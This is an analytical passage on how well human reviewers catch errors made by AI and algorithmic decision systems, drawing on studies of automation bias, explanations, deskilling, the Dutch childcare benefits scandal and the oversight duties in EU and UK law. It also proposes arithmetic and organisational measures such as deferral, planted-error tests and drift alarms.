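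### How good a reviewer has to be

A reviewer can correct a model's mistakes but can also overturn answers that were right. Suppose a model gets a share e of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share c of those mistakes but spoils a share w of the right answers. Review makes the decisions more accurate only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

If the model is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches half of its mistakes corrects 25 decisions. But overturning just 3% of the 950 right answers creates 28 or 29 new mistakes, so the review does more harm than good. If the model were wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer could overturn up to 12.5% of the right answers before that happened. (The formula treats all mistakes alike. An agency that dreads wrongly stopping a family's benefits may accept many needless overrides to prevent one such mistake.)

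*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| People and AI together, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
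|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One set of experiments in the analysis illustrates the last two rows. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. When the task was identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

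Organisations often adopt an opaque model because it predicts better than their staff. In those cases, staff working with the model tend to do worse than the model alone. A hospital that must leave diagnosis to its doctors can still benefit, since doctors generally do better with a model than without one. But the shortfall should concern a regulator who relies on those doctors to catch the model's errors.

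The pattern also holds for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on it. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

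### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Human review is meant to catch a model's errors, but averages across all cases do not show what happens when the model is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied such cases directly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

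| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures on the left include any help from correct suggestions, so the table does not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. A real product would also rarely be wrong 30% of the time. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists made a mistake in more than half of cases, either by following the suggestion or in some other way.

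A study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham compared reading with and without a commercial AI product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without the AI and then, six weeks later, with its marks on the images. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader found 71% of those cancers (about ten) without the AI and 39% (between five and six) with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked at these images slightly less often and for slightly less time when using the AI.

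The same readers handled the AI's false alarms better. In 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39% with its help and only 21% without. The AI's marks came with scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area they would otherwise have worried over. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when working alone, but only two did after the AI had marked three areas and scored them at 35%, 35% and 10%.

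The 60 cases overrepresent the AI's mistakes, so the study is weak evidence of how screening with AI performs overall. In the MASAI trial, women screened with AI had slightly fewer interval cancers than those screened without it, which suggests that gains on other mammograms can make up for losses like these.

False alarms mislead some readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. When the AI wrongly reported one, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. These samples are small, but together with Dratsch's results they suggest that reviewers who could do the job well without the model resist its mistakes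 better.

An organisation's review process can also prevent staff from catching the cases a model misses. If they review only the cases it flags, they may find false alarms but will never see the patients or fraud it missed.

### Whether explanations help reviewers to notice mistakes

If reviewers trust a faulty model because they cannot see its reasons, showing them the reasons should help. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

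Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a biased one. The researchers had trained the biased models to rely on something irrelevant, so that one, for example, predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted plainly wrong areas, such as bones of low density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

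| | Change from unassisted accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

With a biased model, the heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may therefore have done nothing or recovered more than half of the loss, but the result rules out a full recovery.

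The table also shows how often a model can be biased before clinicians would do better without it. Without explanations, the gain from unbiased predictions equals the loss from biased ones when 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, of predictions are biased. With heatmaps, the figure is 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%. Clinicians could do better on average with a model that made biased predictions for one patient in ten, but the harm would fall on a particular group, here patients over 80.

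Other experiments with medical images had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another experiment in the review, 118 people compared types of explanation. Counterfactuals scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts, and these measures don't show whether an explanation helps people catch errors.

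Some studies have found that explanations help. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When both a participant's first answer and the AI's prediction were wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved participants towards the right answer. Explanations can apparently make people reconsider their own reasoning as well as the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) likewise found larger gains over unaided people when the AI's predictions came with explanations, whereas their 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. They caution that such comparisons between experiments do not establish causes. The gains could also come from people following an accurate model more closely, as the accurate model's rows in Jabbour's table suggest, which would not help them catch a bad model's errors.

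### When a readable model makes mistakes harder to see

Heatmaps are approximate, but people can read some models directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps, in four experiments with 3,800 people who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression that used either two factors or eight. Some participants saw its coefficients and others saw only its output. Everyone got the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

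Participants who saw the two-factor model's workings were the best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better to do so. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the number of bedrooms. Surprisingly, participants who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than those who could not.

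The researchers suspected that the extra figures distracted people from the unusual apartment, and their later experiments support this. When participants estimated each price themselves before seeing the model, those who could see its workings got better at correcting it. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared.

This counts against one argument for readable models, that the person handling a case will catch the model's mistake by looking at how it works. It counts much less against having experts study a model, as they did when they found the asthma rule, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants were members of the public assessing one apartment after another. A hospital could reasonably ask specialists to examine a model before launch without expecting nurses to do so during a shift.

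### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers who resist a model's mistakes seem to do so because they know the work, and using the model may erode that knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this erosion at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Their study, which Zhou (2025) summarises and criticises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, covers 1,443 procedures that doctors did without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

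The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The confidence interval for the six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in a comment quoted by Scimex.

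The evidence is only suggestive. The study did not assign doctors to AI at random. The researchers adjusted for differences in sex and sedation between the two groups of patients, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill, so they may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off.

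Whatever the cause, patients whose doctors always have the AI may still be better off. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without. The loss matters when an organisation needs people to work without the AI, for instance if it plans to fall back on their judgement after stopping a faulty model.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

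Reviewers in the experiments had a fair chance to catch errors because they could see the X-ray or the apartment's details and nobody could overrule them. Officials at the Dutch tax authority had far less information. From 2013, the authority used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong. Officials then checked high-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model raised the scores of people without Dutch nationality, and how officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

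An official could still ask the family for invoices and proof of payment and check whether the paperwork was complete, but could not find out whether the family deserved the suspicion. The rules made this worse, because for years the authority, backed by the country's highest administrative court, treated small failings as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit. An official who looked hard enough at a flagged file could often find such a failing, which would seem to confirm the score.

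Even faultless checking would not have removed the discrimination. Suppose that 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 non-Dutch families apply, and that a quarter of the files in each group contain an irregularity. The model flags 2% of the Dutch families and 6% of the non-Dutch families, and officials check every flagged file correctly. They penalise 50 Dutch families and 150 non-Dutch families, although both groups made mistakes equally often. Each penalty is correct under the rules, and no official looking at one file at a time could detect the pattern.

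A list of reasons on the screen would have helped here, because it would have included nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. But someone would also have had to act on a reviewer's warning. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her memo, which concerned a fraud investigation into a childcare agency, not the model. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Even without the model, harsh rules and investigations of whole childcare agencies would have ruined many families.

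### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks cases like this follow from how governments regulate algorithms. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, but an agency can avoid this restriction by adding a nominal reviewer. Some stress that staff may use their discretion. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

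Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Police in London deferred too much to a facial recognition system, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. But American judges often overrule risk scores, typically to detain defendants who would have been released based on their scores. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

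His second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a poor system look safe enough to adopt and provides someone to blame when it fails. This would hold even if reviewers did somewhat better. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The officers took the blame for a system that the chief and the companies had chosen to use.

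The Wisconsin court that upheld Eric Loomis's sentence relied on the same reassurance, allowing judges to use COMPAS as long as they kept their discretion. Green replies that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and must be good enough to rely on if it does. A judge's discretion doesn't establish whether the score changes sentences or whether it is good enough to rely on.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The agency would then have to publish the justification and win public approval before using the system. He does not want to remove human reviewers or ban all algorithms.

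Green himself cites some evidence against his first objection. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the child welfare tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that call screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The screeners also had the caller's allegations and the county's records, so they could form a view of the family without the score. Green also calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight.

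Another reply is that catching errors is not the only reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles, including protecting the dignity of the person affected and giving that person somebody to hold responsible. An official who listens to a family may be worth having even if she rarely changes the result. But this reply does not answer Green's objection to the claim that she makes a faulty model safe. Crootof and colleagues also warn against requiring a human without deciding what role the human should serve.

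Green's alternative makes the people who choose a system accountable for it, but it too needs evidence. A council can approve a weak justification just as easily as a caseworker can accept a weak score. In the Netherlands, public approval would not have protected an unpopular minority if most voters wanted tough action on fraud.

Financial regulators have also questioned human review. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in February 2026 industry participants told the Bank of England that the model was breaking down as generative AI and agents entered core processes. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that regulators had warned that having people check individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible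 for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before the technology arrived. The article's summary attributes these doubts to executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. Another version of the article names IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, instead of the Board.

Their warning concerns generative AI, which can produce far more text than staff could read, so it does not apply directly to a model that scores a few hundred loans a day. Holding an executive accountable can give someone with a budget a reason to find out whether the reviewers are catching errors, though it does not detect errors by itself.

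### What better explanations would fix

Reviewers fail for at least three different reasons, and an organisation that confuses them will buy the wrong remedy.

**No independent information.** The participants judging hotel reviews had only the text, and at 55% accuracy they could tell little from it. The Dutch officials had the family's papers but nothing relevant to the score. Better explanations help most here, if the problem is in the model's reasons. An official who sees "not Dutch" among the reasons learns that the model used nationality, which no invoice could show. If the facts are wrong, an explanation can at best indicate where to look. A caseworker who learns that an unpaid debt raised the score still needs the bank's letter, or a conversation with the family, to discover that the debt belongs to someone else.

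**Reviewers need time and authority to act on an explanation.** An explanation gives a reviewer no power to reverse a decision. Palmen had a well-founded explanation of what had gone wrong, but it changed nothing for the parents at the time. Explanations also take time to read. In the Nottingham study, readers spent 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on a case with four or more. Nine more seconds on each of 400 cases adds an hour of work. If managers do not provide that hour, reviewers will skip the explanations or hurry the rest of the review.

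**Trust built by a model that is usually right.** The clinicians in Jabbour's study had the X-ray and could answer as they liked, but they still followed the biased models. A reviewer whose model is wrong once in 50 cases will check, on average, 49 sound outputs for each mistake, so it is understandable if they stop looking closely. Explanations may add to the trust. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to rely more on wrong recommendations, and one in which this happened even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. A note saying that the apartment was unusual helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants because it told them when to be suspicious without requiring them to understand the model.

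## How to tighten oversight when explanations are weak

An organisation that cannot improve a model's explanations can still change when reviewers see the model's output and which cases they review. It can also prepare to switch the model off. Experiments support some of these measures, and simple arithmetic or practice in other fields supports others.

### Judging the case before seeing the output

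*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, which means making people think about a case as they decide it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. In one forcing design, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they had to click to see it.

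| Right ingredient picked out | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | With forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate on the meals that the AI got wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on them. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first. But answering first has a practical benefit, because a recorded first answer shows what the reviewer thought before the model could influence her and lets the organisation measure how well its staff perform alone.

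Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, so forcing probably lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The table implies that participants got about 72% of those meals right without forcing and 67% with it. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy for any model that is wrong less than about 21% of the time. The five-point drop may be due to chance, but a bank whose model is wrong in 5% of cases should test forcing before requiring it on every file.

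The participants were online workers choosing food, not professionals. They found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much friction can increase mental load and reduce performance.

### What to show the reviewer

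Extra material from an AI can make its wrong answers more persuasive. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labelled items with different kinds of AI help or none. When the AI was wrong, seeing its evidence, reasoning and judgement together roughly halved the odds of a correct label compared with having no help. The estimated odds were also lower for raters who saw only the AI's overall judgement, or help that included no judgement, but these differences were not statistically significant. A cautious design would show the reviewer the original documents and withhold the AI's judgement and reasoning until she has recorded her own view.

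*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results for reviewers. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim, and the claim must meet a list of requirements. The AI assistant did better than unaided people on every requirement. People who used it caught most of its mistakes and did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations, but they gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones.

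One likely reason is that each requirement is narrow enough for a reviewer to check against the court papers. Similarly, a bank could ask a loan officer whether the applicant's stated income matches the payslips, rather than whether she agrees with a risk score.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Many models give a confidence score, such as 90%, with each answer. In selective prediction, the model decides a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold t, and a person decides the rest. Suppose a benefits agency has tested its model and its unaided staff on the same 1,000 applications.

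| Model's confidence | Applications | Model's errors | Staff's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 12 | 30 |
| 80% to 95% | 250 | 30 | 35 |
| Below 80% | 150 | 45 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 87 | 95 |

With t at 80%, staff decide 150 applications and the total is 12 + 30 + 30 = 72 errors, fewer than either the model or the staff would make alone. More human involvement is not always safer. Raising t to 95% gives staff another 250 applications, but total errors rise to 77 because staff do slightly worse than the model in the middle band.

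Learning to defer also takes account of how good the people are. Developers train a rule on past cases that both the model and the staff have answered, and the rule sends a case to a person when

P(person is wrong) + cost of review < P(model is wrong)

with the cost expressed on the same scale as the errors. For example, the model may be 90% sure about a self-employed applicant, but the agency may have a specialist who gets 97% of such cases right. The rule needs many unaided answers from staff, and it goes out of date when the specialist leaves.

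Both methods fail when the model is confident and wrong. A model that had learned the asthma pattern would have been confident that asthmatic patients were safe, so a confidence threshold would have kept their cases from reaching doctors. The agency should therefore also send staff a random sample of the confident cases, without the model's answer. Under deferral, any confident cases that nobody reviews are decided solely by automated means, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies when those decisions significantly affect people.

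### A second reader who works independently

A second reader adds most when she has seen neither the model's output nor her colleague's answer. Among the cancers that the AI had missed in the Nottingham study, the median reader overlooked 29% without its marks and 61% with them. If two readers' misses were independent, the chance that at least one of them would find such a cancer would be

- 63% if both saw the marks (1 − 0.61²),
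- 82% if only one did (1 − 0.61 × 0.29), and
- 92% if neither did (1 − 0.29²).

Some tumours are hard for everyone to see, so the real gain from a second reader is smaller, but the order should hold.

Second readers are expensive, so the MASAI trial used them only for the mammograms that the AI scored as highest risk. This saves work, but if the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one reader has a chance to catch it. Sending a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to a second reader would show how often the first reader misses something.

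### Time and power to disagree

A loan officer who needs ten minutes to check a file can review 42 in a seven-hour day. If her manager expects 100, she cannot check them all properly. Besides enough time, she needs a source of information outside the model, such as a phone call to the applicant, and the power to change the result without asking the department that bought the model.

Overriding an AI system should take no more effort than approving its output. If approval takes one click and an override takes a form and a manager's signature, staff will learn to approve. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that current systems penalise the person who overrides them. McClune also recounts a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A heavy workload makes it tempting for reviewers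 to ask another model, but those who do are no longer an independent check.

### Limits on use, staged rollout and drift alarms

Some safeguards work before a case reaches a reviewer. A hospital could withhold the score from Epic's second sepsis model until the patient's first blood count arrives, because the model is unreliable without one. The hospital can set this limit without understanding how the model calculates the score, but someone must first have identified this weakness.

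A staged rollout reduces the number of people an unknown fault can harm. Suppose a lender receives 20,000 applications a month and lets a new model handle a random 5% of them. A fault that affects one applicant in 100 would harm about 10 people in the first month instead of 200, and the lender could fairly compare the model's results with those for the other applications. But borrowers may take a year or more to default, so a month at 5% tests the software and the staff's routines better than it tests the lending decisions.

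After the rollout, a drift alarm warns staff that the cases or outputs have changed. Lenders often use the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the share of cases that fell into group i during testing and aᵢ is the share now. A common rule of thumb is to investigate above 0.1 and act above 0.25. In the early months of COVID-19, the share of patients who set off Epic's first sepsis alarm rose from 9% to 21%. With patients divided into those who set off the alarm and those who did not, the index would have been about 0.12, barely enough to prompt an investigation.

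An alarm based on chance variation would have responded more strongly. In a hospital with 1,000 patients a week and a usual rate of 9%, chance would rarely push the weekly rate above 12%, so 21% would have triggered the alarm immediately. Neither measure shows whether the predictions have become less accurate, and both are useful mainly because they give a warning before the outcomes are known.

### Halts and a fallback that works

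An automatic halt, like the circuit breakers proposed for explainability waivers, stops the model when a monitored measure passes a limit. A stricter limit catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms. A daily check with a 1% chance of a false alarm would stop a sound model three or four times a year. The system could alert a person at a lower limit and stop the model only at a higher one. Staff must also know when the model has stopped, because a nurse may take a silent sepsis alarm to mean that a patient is not at risk.

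OSFI expects Canadian banks and insurers to have contingency plans for a model that becomes unavailable, deteriorates or fails. It also wants them to keep a retired model for a set period as a benchmark or fallback. A documented fallback can still be too small. If a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and its staff can decide 200 by hand, a five-day halt creates a backlog of 4,000.

Working without the model for one day each quarter would expose that shortage and give staff practice. The practice matters if the drop in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres reflected a loss of skill.

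### How to read an override rate

Organisations can easily count how often reviewers overrule a model, but the figure is easy to misread. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) distinguishes corrective overrides, in which a person rejects a wrong output, from detrimental ones, in which the person rejects a right one. A simple count adds them together. If the model is wrong in a share e of cases, and reviewers correct a share c of its mistakes and overturn a share w of its right answers, then

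override rate = c × e + w × (1 − e)

Very different situations can produce the same rate.

| | Model wrong (e) | Mistakes corrected (c) | Right answers overturned (w) | Override rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, attentive reviewers | 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 1% | 4 |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewers | 10% | 8% | 0.2% | 1% | 94 |
| Bad model, good reviewers | 20% | 80% | 1% | 17% | 48 |
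| Poor model, reviewers who overrule too much | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% | 110 |

Planted errors can tell these situations apart. Airport security has long used a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to test the screeners. A lender could take closed cases whose right answers it knows, attach wrong outputs to some of them and mix them into the reviewers' queue. The share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch is an estimate of c. Closed cases with right outputs give an estimate of w. The lender can then work out the model's own error rate:

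e = (override rate − w) / (c − w)

If the override rate is 1% and w is 0.2%, a catch rate of 80% implies that the model is wrong in about 1% of cases, while a catch rate of 8% implies that it is wrong in about 10%.

The test needs enough planted cases to estimate c precisely. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the interval runs from 50% to 69%. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real ones, because reviewers who catch absurd mistakes may still miss plausible ones. The lender should tell staff that it runs these tests and make sure no planted error reaches a customer.

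OSFI lists "excessive overrides" among the reasons to retire a model. The bottom two rows of the table give reason to test the reviewers before retiring the model. An organisation should also compare overrides across groups of people, in case its reviewers are harsher on some than others, as American judges have often been when using risk scores.

### Who can withdraw the model

Somebody has to act on these measurements. OSFI wants every model to have a named owner who coordinates its monitoring and keeps its documentation, but it allows the owner to be the model's developer or user. Naming an owner therefore makes it clear whom to ask, but it doesn't provide independent challenge. The organisation also needs reviewers whose pay and promotion don't depend on the model's success.

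Complaints can reveal patterns that nobody reviewing single files would notice. Suppose a lender upholds 12 of 20 complaints from self-employed applicants and 3 of 60 from everyone else. If it records complaints only as customer service matters, the people monitoring the model may never see the difference. A low number of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because people who don't know that a model was involved, or why it counted against them, are unlikely to complain about it.

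Staff warnings should also go to someone outside the department that wanted the model, and that person should be able to withdraw it. The University of Michigan acted on its nurses' complaints about sepsis alarms, but the Dutch tax authority did not act on Sandra Palmen's memo. It helps to agree on what would justify withdrawal before the organisation comes to depend on the model.

### Wood and Rebera on trained judgement

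Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, base oversight on the character and training of the people who use a system. They write mainly about the armed forces. An experienced commander notices things that no rule lists, and they think she can learn to judge an opaque system in the same way, much as a handler learns to read an animal.

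On one view, judgement is a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, and a commander should not use an opaque system by default. She should consider one only if she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for later decisions, and if neither her colleagues nor a more predictable system could relieve her. If she has delegated correctly, she should have almost no judgement left at the end of the day. Superiors should take this choice away from any commander who lacks the character or experience to make it.

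This default would help preserve skills, because people would use the system less routinely. But Wood and Rebera offer an argument and do not test whether trained judgement catches errors. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues only partly supports their argument, because experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but even experienced radiologists often followed them.

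Supervisors also need feedback to develop intuition about a system. A guard who checks video footage after each alert soon learns when the system mistakes a harmless object for a weapon, but a loan officer waits years to learn which borrowers default, and never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. A supervisor whose judgement is worn out by the end of the day is also less likely to notice an error. Wood and Rebera present their approach as one layer of protection alongside technical and institutional ones, which is the most plausible way to use it.

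### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets out how providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (Article 14) and the duties of deployers (Article 26). The current texts are on the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages.

| Measure | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Resisting automation bias | The system must enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency (Article 14) |
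| Second reader | Two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum (Article 14) |
| Power to overrule | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output (Article 14), and the deployer must give them the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
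| Halts | The system needs a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state (Article 14), and the deployer must suspend a system that it has reason to think may present a risk as the Act defines it (Article 26) |
| Monitoring | The deployer must monitor the system in line with its instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26) |

Neither article requires reviewers to judge a case before seeing the output, or requires the deployer to measure how many errors they catch. Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak substitute for these measures. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which measures at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common pitfalls did. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and so neglects how design and context cause the bias.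 A deployer controls much of that context, including the reviewers' workload.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems was available, on quality management. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave compliance to later guidelines. Deployers that want to be ready by December 2027 will have to work out much of the detail themselves.

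### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

British law now gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new articles generally allow significant decisions made solely by automated means, most of which Article 22 prohibited. Organisations must provide safeguards, including information about the decision, a chance to challenge it and human intervention, and stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

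A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The same test appears in the separate rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Approving whatever the model recommends would probably not count as meaningful involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

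The ICO examined how more than 30 employers used automated tools in recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. Hogan Lovells reported that the final version was due in the summer, so organisations should check for it before relying on the draft.

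An employer whose recruiters almost never depart from the model's ranking may struggle to show that their involvement is meaningful. The low override rate doesn't prove that recruiters are simply deferring to the model, since the ranking may be good. Records of recruiters' judgements before they saw the ranking, and of how often they caught errors planted in it, would be much better evidence of meaningful involvement than a policy stating that a person makes the final decision.

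### What stronger oversight costs

If recording a first judgement adds five minutes to each case, doing so for 1,000 applications takes 83 hours. The benefits agency could instead do it for the 150 uncertain applications and a random 5% of the other 850, which would take about 16 hours. In emergencies, even a short delay may do more harm than the errors it prevents. A hospital could let doctors act on an urgent alarm immediately and have a second doctor review a sample of cases the next day.

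Reviewers can also cancel out the accuracy advantage that justified using the opaque model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the rejection of correct advice under-reliance, which may be more common when people can't see the reasons for the advice. Suppose an opaque model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and a readable one makes 60. Reviewers correct 20% of the opaque model's mistakes and overturn 2% of its right answers, compared with 30% and 1% for the readable model. After review, the opaque model's decisions include 59 mistakes and the readable model's about 51.

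| Per 1,000 decisions | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 50 | 60 |
| Mistakes corrected | 10 | 18 |
| Right answers overturned | 19 | 9 |
| Wrong after review | 59 | 51 |

The more accurate model ends up with more wrong decisions. The result could reverse with different reviewers, for example if a readable model's figures distracted them, as happened with the apartment prices. An organisation that plans to have people review every decision should therefore test both models with its own reviewers and include the cost of their time in the comparison.

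## What the record of the decision should contain

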